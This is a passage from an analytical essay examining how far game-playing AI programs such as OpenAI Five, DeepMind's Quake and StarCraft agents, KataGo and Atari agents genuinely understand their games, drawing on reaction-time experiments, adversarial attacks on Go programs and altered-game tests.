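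The differences in interface mostly favoured the program. It received a full update on every visible unit 7.5 times a second, while a human player has to move the view around the map and click on units to inspect them. It could also calculate the exact range of its attacks, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. But OpenAI's data left out a few small details that people can get from the screen. Berner and colleagues did not think these differences gave either side a significant advantage, but they reported no match that tested this.

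The program's reaction times were closer to those of people. In June 2018 Brockman estimated its average at 82.5 milliseconds, according to The Register. By the OG match the average was 217 milliseconds, ranging from 167 to 267 depending on when an event fell in the program's observation cycle. People take about 250 milliseconds to respond to a visual signal in laboratory tests, and probably longer in a game of Dota, where they may be looking elsewhere. Irpan thought the program now looked like "a player with really good mechanics" and no longer seemed superhuman in its handling.

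The average reaction time of 217 milliseconds still understates the program's advantage in a team fight. All five heroes receive the same information at the same moment, and none of them has to notice it or tell the others. If they attack one enemy together within a quarter of a second, spectators see excellent teamwork, but a human team with the same plan would need longer to carry it out. No experiment shows how many of the program's fights were decided by this advantage.

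### The Quake tournament

DeepMind tested the FTW agents under more controlled conditions. Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and ran five tournaments of eight players each. Each participant played two games against scripted bots, then seven in randomly formed teams, with people and agents as partners and opponents. The players did not know which kinds of agent they were playing with, and they could not communicate. The maps were new to humans and agents.

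A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans, and no human pair beat an agent pair. This is evidence that the agents' skill carried over to new maps of the familiar kind. It is weaker evidence of how they compare with a good human team, because the participants were not professionals and played this version of Quake for only 45 minutes, in nine five-minute games. The ban on communication kept the conditions equal, since the agents could not send messages either, but it also took away human players' usual way of coordinating.

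The agents tagged opponents faster and more accurately than people did. They attempted to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80 per cent of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48 per cent for humans. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying, so accurate tagging can win a game even if a player's other decisions are ordinary. But people saw a sharper picture than the agents' 84 by 84 pixels and had finer control over their aim. About 17 per cent of human tags were at long range, compared with 0.5 per cent of the agents' tags.

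### Making the agents slower and less accurate

To test how much tagging mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues randomly discarded some of the agents' tags, without retraining the agents. As tagging accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent, slightly below the human level, the agents' win rate fell from 100 to 90 per cent. With accuracy similar to that of humans, the agents still won more often than humans did. The main text of the 2018 preprint presents this as evidence that tagging was only one factor in their success.

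According to the supplementary material, the agents and the humans in this test each played against scripted bots of medium strength, so the test did not show whether the less accurate agents would beat people. The weakened agents won more games than the humans did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. Better accuracy may therefore account for much of the 16-flag gap in the tournament. The test could also have underestimated the agents, because they had trained with accurate tagging and had no chance to adapt, for example by avoiding fights they could no longer win.

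Discarding tags also increased the average time before a successful tag, which gave the researchers a rough way to test speed. Against the same bots, the agents' win rate did not change with delays of up to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds. Humans averaged 627 milliseconds, and this method could not slow the agents that much. The researchers therefore showed that the agents could beat bots without their full accuracy or speed, but not that they could beat people without these advantages.

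The version published in *Science* in 2019 kept the preprint's figure of 16 flags and included a better experiment. Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. If nothing else about their behaviour changed, this would raise their average response from 258 to about 525 milliseconds, close to the human figure. Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent. Professional games testers, who were specifically looking for weaknesses, won 30 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together to beat a multiplayer video* reported that they won 25 per cent against the original agents.

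Fast reactions were therefore not necessary for beating most people. They may still have helped, since no pair of humans had beaten a pair of agents in the original tournament. However, differences between the two studies make a direct comparison unreliable. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did but picked up, captured and recovered more flags, which suggests that their advantage came from better positioning and timing.

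The experiment did not control for every other difference between the agents and people. Players with similar numbers of tags can differ in accuracy, because one can miss more often and still reach the same total. Few people can control their movement as consistently as the agents did, and efficient movement alone leads to more flag captures. Better positioning might come from anticipating opponents, from a well-practised habit of visiting certain places, or from wasting no time on the way. These explanations imply very different things about planning, and slowing the agents down does not distinguish between them.

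### AlphaStar and the limits of averages

The matches played by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, were an earlier case in which an average made a contest seem more equal than it was. In StarCraft each player commands a whole army, so the number of actions per minute matters more than reaction time. In December 2018 AlphaStar won all ten of its private games against two professionals. When DeepMind announced the results the following month, it argued that speed did not explain them, because AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent.

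Critics replied that the average included long quiet periods. During battles, AlphaStar's rate could rise above 1,000 actions per minute, and nearly every action was precise, while some of a professional's clicks are repetitions or have no effect. It used these bursts to move damaged units out of danger one by one while the rest kept fighting. Irpan noted that some of its successful tactics seemed to require such very fine control. The first versions could also see all visible parts of the map without moving a camera. A later version that had to move the camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals, though it had also had less training.

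For later tests, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera view. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that the program had reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the public server, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. Good decisions must have accounted for a large share of that success. But reaching Grandmaster was a different result from winning ten straight games against professionals, and no one could tell from those earlier wins how much of AlphaStar's strength would remain under the new limits.

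OpenAI did not run a comparable test of its Dota program, OpenAI Five. The 217-millisecond figure measures how soon the program could first respond to an event, not how precisely or how often it acted during a fight. A match with restricted access to the map, or with separate delays for each hero, would have shown better how much the interface contributed.

### Practice and the credit for each win

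Unlike advantages such as quick reactions, which can win a game without good decisions, practice is one way of learning to make good decisions. A large difference in practice therefore does not make a match unfair, but it does weaken the evidence for a general capacity, as Chollet argued.

The difference in practice was largest in Dota. Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little more than three years of play, and OpenAI Five's 45,000 years were over 13,000 times as much. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three days before its 100–0 win, while a professional who played five games a day for 30 years would play fewer than 55,000. Each FTW agent trained on about 450,000 five-minute games, or roughly four years of continuous play. DeepMind's training chart shows the agents passing the strong human players after about 180,000 games, or less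 than two years. A dedicated human player could play that much over a career, although the people in the tournament had spent less than an hour on this version of the game and relied on skills they had learned elsewhere.

In Go, the programs won almost entirely because they chose better moves, with the help of search and an enormous amount of practice. The people who lost to AlphaGo had no handicap in speed or control.

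The Dota wins are harder to attribute to separate causes. The draft program and the human-written scripts contributed, and the shared, instant view of the game helped in ways that nobody measured. But the long run of wins after August 2018 makes it very likely that the trained policy made good strategic decisions within its 17-hero version of the game. A program that only reacted quickly would probably have kept losing to teams that had already learned to beat it on strategy.

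The best evidence from Quake comes from the delayed agents, which beat most human players without unusually fast reactions. At least part of their success therefore came from where they went and what they did with the flags. The original agents were also much better at tagging, so their 16-flag lead is not a good measure of that part.

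## Opponents set to find weaknesses

OG had only two games to learn how OpenAI Five played, and like most opponents of these programs, it was trying to play well. Good play mostly leads to the kinds of situations a program has practised. An opponent who only wants to find a mistake can try strange strategies and repeat whatever works.

### Four days against the public

OpenAI had reason to expect such opponents to succeed. In 2017, its one-against-one bot beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reports that the bot's flaws became apparent when OpenAI offered spectators a free in-game item for beating it. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had known clever strategies would exploit that bot, but did not know how far this was true of OpenAI Five.

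OpenAI Five faced a small test of this kind in August 2018, when it lost a game in which the audience had picked its heroes. Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 per cent, according to OpenAI, compared with 95 and 76.2 per cent in the two games it won that day. The loss is weak evidence about the quality of its decisions, because a team with the wrong heroes may lose however well it plays.

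The public trial in April 2019, called OpenAI Five Arena, was much larger. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4 per cent of them. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues report that human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent.

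Some teams learned more than the average shows. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that no team won until the program had played 459 games, more than six hours into the trial. Players then used Reddit and Discord to share what they had noticed. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so a strategy that worked once could work again. "The bots are locked," wrote the Swedish player Niklas Högström, quoted in Vice's *We Will Win*. "They are not learning, but we humans are." Teams that won at least once won 24 per cent of their games, and one team won ten in a row. A team with an even chance in every game would win ten straight only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a reliable method.

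ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team spread its attacks across Dota's three lanes, the paths that creeps follow to the enemy base. The team avoided large fights, on which OpenAI Five relied heavily, and killed the program's creeps before they came near the team's base. Buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are close, so the program's heroes could not break through. The team's heroes used invisibility to escape ambushes, attack buildings and run away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the program's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the program reacted.

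Greg Brockman of OpenAI concluded that no one had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots suffer from. That is a fair description of the Arena results, since the winning method needed five skilled players who could coordinate, and the 115 people who beat the program were on average very highly ranked. Brockman also said the trial gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert". The evidence for that is much weaker, because the average team played only slightly more than two games. By comparison, KataGo, the open-source Go program, had been in public use for about three years before researchers published a way to beat it almost every time.

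The ten wins also raise doubts about whether OpenAI Five plans. A player who foresaw the consequences of leaving the ancient exposed would have sent heroes home early, even against an unfamiliar attack. But no published analysis shows what the network was responding to in those games, and Brockman blamed some of the program's weaknesses on its hand-written scripts, which training could not change. He thought the program could have learned to deal with invisibility.

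DeepMind's search for weaknesses in its Quake agents was much smaller. Only two professional games testers took part, and with twelve hours of practice they won 25 per cent of their games against the original agents. Twelve hours allows at most 144 five-minute games, which leaves many strategies untried.

### How to train an opponent against one program

A computer can search for weaknesses for much longer than a person can. Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies against the Go program KataGo. An adversarial policy is trained only to beat one particular opponent. It plays legally, by placing stones or passing, and never alters the other program.

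The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn during the attack. They could give its network any position and read the output, but they did not use its internal parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

The adversary started as a random network and played repeatedly against the frozen victim. The researchers wanted it to find a specific weakness, so they trained it only on its own moves. If it had also learned to copy KataGo's moves, it might have become just another strong Go player.

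The adversary's tree search differs from the one used in self-play only in how it predicts the opponent's moves. In self-play, a program uses its own network, because its opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary uses KataGo's network instead, so it can find lines of play that would fail against a sensible opponent but succeed because KataGo responds badly. In the main experiments, the adversary predicted moves from KataGo's network alone, without running KataGo's search, to save computation.

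An untrained network loses almost every game against a superhuman program, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore built a curriculum from the versions of KataGo that its developers publish from throughout its training. The adversary first played an early, weak version and moved on to a later one whenever it won often enough. After it could beat the latest version, the researchers gradually let KataGo search more before each move.

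### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the large areas that KataGo controlled. Human players would remove these stones as dead, leaving KataGo far ahead. But KataGo plays under computer rules, in which the stones stay on the board and an empty area scores only if it touches stones of a single colour. The scattered stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on the points in its corner.

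This adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The trick is in one way a technicality, since a human referee would award KataGo the game. However, KataGo had trained under these rules, so it had the opportunity to learn when passing loses.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers started a new attack, which seemed to be failing for a long time. One of them recalled in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered stopping the run and continued only because it had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

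### The cyclic attack

The new adversary won by capturing a ring of stones. Suppose the adversary, playing White, has a few stones near the middle of the board, and KataGo, playing Black, surrounds them with a square ring of 20 stones, six to a side. The ring encloses 16 points. If the white stones inside die, Black owns that whole part of the board.

White now plays around the outside of the ring, so that the ring has white stones on both sides. The ring touches 12 points inside and 24 outside, so it has at most 36 liberties. Once White has filled all but three of these points, three more moves will capture all 20 stones. Black can still save them by making two eyes, connecting the ring to a safe group, or capturing some of the surrounding white stones. If Black does none of these, White gains the 36 points that Black seemed to own, which changes the margin by 72.

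In the real games, KataGo repeatedly missed chances to save its ring. For most of the game, it usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. Wang and colleagues measure search in visits, the number of search iterations the program runs before each move. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which they estimate makes it much stronger than any human. The adversary won 82 per cent of games at one million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, but each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits and did no better with more, so it was not winning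 by looking further ahead.

The attack does not show that KataGo is unable to plan, because its search does compare future positions. But the search relies on the network's move probabilities and position evaluations. If the network assigns a low probability to the moves that would save the ring and evaluates the ring as safe, the search compares future positions using the wrong values. A longer search corrects the mistake only when it comes close enough to the capture for the danger to be obvious.

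Training the adversary took 14.0 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. That is a lot for an attack, but far too little to produce a better Go player by ordinary means, and the adversary played Go very poorly. According to *Human games*, Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The comparison was slightly unfair to the adversary, which predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but other beginners also beat it when the team put it on a public Go server. A novice can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, although KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat the novice. This is an exception to the idea that strong play in Go is nearly transitive.

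### A person repeats the attack

If the adversary had only memorised a sequence of moves that confuses one network, we could infer little from its success about Go programs in general. Results against two other superhuman programs were mixed at first. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* describes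 how Pelrine played in the corners to draw the program's moves away while he slowly completed the encirclement. He said a human player would easily spot this plan.

An experienced player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explained why Pelrine's version of the attack worked so much better against other programs than the adversary's did. All the neural-network programs misjudge the same final positions, but they choose different moves on the way there. The adversary had learned to rely on KataGo's particular habits, and it sometimes made mistakes even after reaching a winning position because KataGo never punished them. The people who use the attack understand why it works, unlike the adversary that discovered it. They close off the opponent's chances once they are ahead, so their plan depends less on which program they face.

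A second team, Timbers and colleagues, used nearly the same method to train an opponent against a program of the same type, a copy of AlphaZero that DeepMind had built. The opponent won 90 per cent of games when the program played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version was at least as strong as one of the top 200 professionals. It is unclear whether the two teams found different weaknesses, because Timbers and colleagues published few details of their games, but an early description of a fault in how the program judged passes sounds much like the passing trick.

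These results made the word "superhuman" harder to use. One explainer is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's creator, David Wu, was more precise, telling Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which one was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training against that version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, building the ring in a slightly different way.

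*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. The table shows how often the adversaries won.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
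| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Cyclic, long ring | 512 | 81% |
| A program built on a transformer | Cyclic, crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 and May 2024 versions came from KataGo's normal training, which by then included more ring positions. The "gift" attack was new and did not involve a ring. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to take one stone back. Superko, a rule in most rule sets that forbids recreating an earlier whole-board position, blocks the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, so it had the necessary information.

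For the second defence, the researchers took the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked and alternated between training it and training an adversary, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it had trained against, as long as it could search a little. But the last adversary, which it had not trained against, used a smaller group inside the ring and won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary without using any of the intermediate versions. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program. It still rediscovered a cyclic attack, although its win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096.

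The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo was then a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the board and combines information from neighbouring points over many layers. Several people suspected that this made it hard to recognise a large ring. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so the researchers trained one to play Go. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. A cyclic adversary still beat it in 78 per cent of games when it used twice as many visits.

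All three defences offered some protection. The new adversaries usually needed more computation or lost more often when KataGo searched deeply. But to a human player, the new rings pose almost the same problem as the old ones, because a player who knows that a surrounded ring can die will also see the danger when the ring is longer or has fewer stones inside. Tseng and colleagues found that the defended networks did not generalise in this way, and that a person could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

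### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since those tests. Its developers continued to train it on particular blind spots and misjudgements through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. In October 2025, version 1.16.4 added an experimental cache, off by default, that lets the program reuse a refutation it has found deeper in its analysis of a game.

In July 2026 the project released its first official transformer networks, and in late August it began using them to generate its training games. KataGo's training site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. However, their strength was measured in games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness that all of them share. The site reports no match between the new networks and an adversary trained against them. The earlier transformer was defeated, which is a reason not to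 assume that the change of architecture solved the problem, but that program was trained with less than 4 per cent of the computation used for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Finding out whether the 2026 networks are still vulnerable would require a new attack on them.

### What KataGo gets wrong

Fights over which groups live decide many professional Go games, and KataGo wins such fights. It must therefore have some way of judging groups that works in nearly all the positions strong players reach, so its mistakes cannot be explained by saying it has no concept of a living group at all. But a general understanding would have to cover groups of any shape, and KataGo misjudges large rings.

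According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. As a hypothetical example of how a local method could fail, a network might pass information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. This could work well in a chain with two ends, but in a ring the same information might come round again, causing the network to count some liberties twice.

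There is some evidence that the fault lies in a specific part of KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few channels (parts of a layer's output) diverged sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. The network therefore responds to rings, but in a way that leads to the wrong judgement.

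The transformer also lost, so convolution alone is unlikely to be the cause. Architecture may still matter, since the transformer program had only 16 layers and was weaker than KataGo with equal search. Tseng and colleagues also mention a program that combined the two kinds of network and handled cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional one, though it still made mistakes. They suspect that the cause is self-play instead. A program that trains only against itself encounters few strategies that it would not use, so training may never expose the exceptions to its way of evaluating groups.

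A developer of KataGo gave a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Races to capture large groups take an enormous number of forms, and self-play explores the ordinary ones fairly well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over to them well enough. Rings also have a huge number of variations, depending on their size, their eyes, the groups inside them and the liberties on each side. An adversary stops after finding one or two that work, so correcting those leaves many others.

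The gift attack has a similar explanation. According to the developer, similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, where superko makes no difference and giving up the stones is harmless. The network's predictions in these positions do not change when the superko rule changes. It seems to have learned that the shape is safe, which is almost always true, without learning why. In both attacks, KataGo applies a judgement that worked well in training to positions where the reason for it no longer holds.

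### Human blind spots and frozen networks

Strong human players also overlook captures, so KataGo may just have different blind spots, and an attacker had unlimited opportunities to look for them. No one can play millions of games against a Go champion who stays exactly the same throughout. If someone could, a trained adversary might find sequences of moves that reliably fooled the champion too.

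This comparison is a good reason not to treat any single error as proof that a capacity is missing. But the error exposed by the cyclic attack is more basic than an ordinary oversight. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against it. The usual explanations for poor performance don't apply either, because KataGo has the whole board as input, needs no physical skill and can compute for over an hour. Its failure under those conditions is strong evidence that its grasp of capture is narrower than its results against professionals suggest.

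A related defence is that KataGo cannot learn during the test. A person who lost a large ring would watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo's frozen network does not change after a loss, so an opponent needs to discover a trick only once. The same was true of OpenAI Five in Arena. A long series of identical defeats therefore exaggerates the difference between a program and a person, who would probably not fall for the same plan ten times in a row. Tseng and colleagues suggest that programs could defend themselves better if they updated while an attacker was still searching for an exploit.

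The objection explains why the losses repeat, but not why KataGo misjudged the ring to begin with. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of training KataGo on many examples of rings. After nine rounds of this training, KataGo could defeat the adversaries it had met but still lost to new versions of the same idea. A person who had understood the first ring would have needed far fewer examples to recognise the next. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo too difficult to exploit. If so, it might improve by learning the variations one after another, which would make it safer in practice without giving it the general rule that a beginner uses.

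## The same game with something changed

An adversary exposes a program's weaknesses by steering an ordinary game into strange positions. Researchers can also look for them by changing the game itself. They keep the goal but alter one feature, such as a colour, a rule or an enemy's behaviour, and let the trained program play without further learning. If the program understands the game, its score should hold up about as well as a person's would after the same change.

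A lower score on an altered game is weak evidence of a flaw in what the agent learned, because the altered game may simply be harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that early tests had this problem. In 2018 Farebrother and colleagues showed that DQN, a standard method for learning Atari games, did badly on more complex versions of games it had learned. CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020) generate new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one layout, but a low score on a harder level could still be due to the difficulty.

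Blüml and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that make a game easier. For example, a player who chooses actions for the right reasons should do at least as well after dangerous enemies are removed, so added difficulty cannot explain a sharp fall in performance.

### Easier Atari games

HackAtari is a collection of altered games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Reinforcement learning researchers have used the original games as a standard test for over a decade, and the best agents score above human level on all of them. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari alters them by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game is running.

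The study tested six kinds of agent that play from the pixels on the screen: DQN, three later variants of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO (the training method OpenAI used for Dota) and IMPALA. It also tested object-centred agents, which receive the objects on the screen separately, for example as a list of positions. All the agents are model-free. Most had practised the original game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. The researchers then tested them on 17 games and 32 variations, with 30 attempts at each version.

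For comparison, 160 people completed an online study, and the researchers analysed results from 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. The researchers did not recruit professional gamers, who might do well at any game and so reveal little about adaptation.

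The study measured the change in performance as

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score in the original game, R is the score from pressing buttons at random, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. A value of −1 means that the player has fallen to the level of random play. The correction for random play matters because some alterations also change how easily points come. In the altered version of Asterix, random play scores about 2,060 instead of 220.

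The table gives average scores before and after the change in seven of the games.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo | No enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
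| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, though their performance dropped less there than the agents' did. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more overall.

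People's improvement may come partly from practice, since everyone played the altered version last, and beginners with low scores had plenty of room to improve. The agents still outscored people in several altered games, including Space Invaders. The paper's title therefore sounds broader than its result, and a footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind. But neither practice nor low starting scores can explain why an agent that had mastered Freeway could hardly cross the road when nothing on it moved.

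Kangaroo shows how a high score can be misleading about what an agent has learned. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, and she earns points for fruit, for punching enemies and for reaching the joey. According to Blüml and colleagues, agents learn to put fighting enemies ahead of the rescue. The PPO agent scored 13,525 points in the original game but nothing when the enemies were removed, although the way to the joey was now safe. It would have been wrong to infer from the first score that the agent could plan a route to the joey. In the original game, the agent was doing what it had been trained to do, because fighting earned points.

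### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and a player scores when the other misses. The first to reach 21 wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the agent can usually estimate the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle.

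In Pong, an agent can learn to position its paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. This is shortcut learning, or relying on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but does not determine it. To test for it, HackAtari freezes the opponent whenever the ball moves towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so the change does not disadvantage a player who follows it.

The PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Random play loses by about 20.6 in both versions, so the agent's margin over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 85 per cent. By the same measure, people improved by 55 per cent. They still lost by 12 points, only slightly better than the agent, but the change had not taken away anything they depended on.

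Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent's choices had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were following the ball, but they did not show how the agent used that information.

### Agents that held up better

Agents can learn Pong without relying on the shortcut. IMPALA still won by 6 points against the frozen opponent, and two object-centred versions of the PPO agent won by 12. Across all the variations, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method may be responsible, but they did not test this. IMPALA's average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. It scored zero in the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, so its high average does not mean that it could adapt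 to every simple change.

SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree based on the objects in the game, had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-centred agents, since they receive objects that have already been identified. Most changes to how a game works still greatly reduced their performance. Better perception therefore solves part of the problem but does not ensure that an agent bases its actions on the right features of the game.

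Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found the same general result in *JAXtari*, for which they rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that researchers could edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games did worse under most modifications, and in several games, changing only the characters' images ruined the agents' play. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy. An agent that keeps playing the old strategy after such a change has failed to adapt, but it may have understood the original game well.

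### Unusual positions in Go and chess

In board games, researchers can keep the rules and choose a position that tests one idea, such as the ladder in Go. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender adds a stone and gets a second, and the attacker takes one away again. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the group dies, or one of the defender's stones, which saves it. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the fight before it begins. Teachers show ladders to beginners, who can follow the zigzag with a finger.

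ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program modelled on AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A ladder can run for dozens of moves, each with only one sensible reply. A person repeats the same step, but a search program has to reach the end of the sequence or rely on a network's guess about the outcome.

Life-and-death problems, which are about whether a group can survive, also contain positions that rarely come up in play. Shih and colleagues report that AlphaZero-like programs have not settled a notoriously difficult problem from the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Their own solver, which combines a network with a search that can prove its answers, solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each, but its network misjudged rare patterns. In one problem, the network gave a probability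 of 0.13 to the move that eventually solved it and 0.24 to another move. One version of the solver spent about 300,000 search steps on that other move first.

Some of the solver's answers differed from the book's without being wrong. In one problem it saved its group with a move that the book counts as a failure because the move secures less territory, but the solver's only goal was survival. Anyone who compares a program with human experts has to check for such differences in goals before calling an answer wrong.

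In a chess fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can never break through. A person can often see this from the arrangement. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may keep reporting a winning advantage, because the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of each line.

Consistency checks don't require knowing the correct evaluation. In a chess position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the correct evaluation, so a program should evaluate both versions the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, two of the strongest chess programs, violated this requirement and three others when Fluri and colleagues tested them. The other three involved positions with only one legal move, positions with the two sides swapped, and positions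 before and after the program's own recommended move.

Search repairs many of these inconsistencies. Méndez and colleagues found deviations in Stockfish on a set of more than 40,000 positions when it looked only ten single moves ahead. Martin and colleagues later found it much more consistent when it searched deeper, and they report that for each position the differences disappear at some depth. The quick evaluation therefore doesn't always score symmetric positions equally, but the complete program can come close to doing so. KataGo, however, lost most games to the cyclic attack even with ten million search steps per move.

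Language models did far worse on this kind of test. Hu and colleagues gave six of them 500 pairs of rotated positions, and even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6 per cent of the pairs. These models were not superhuman chess players, so their failure is weak evidence about programs that are.

A chess network without search did better than these examples might suggest. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer that learned only by imitating games. It still followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. But against people on the website Lichess, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess. Comparing it with people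 is fairer than comparing it with a program that calculates everything afresh, because shuffling the pieces also makes people's memorised openings useless.

### Systems that trained on changing games

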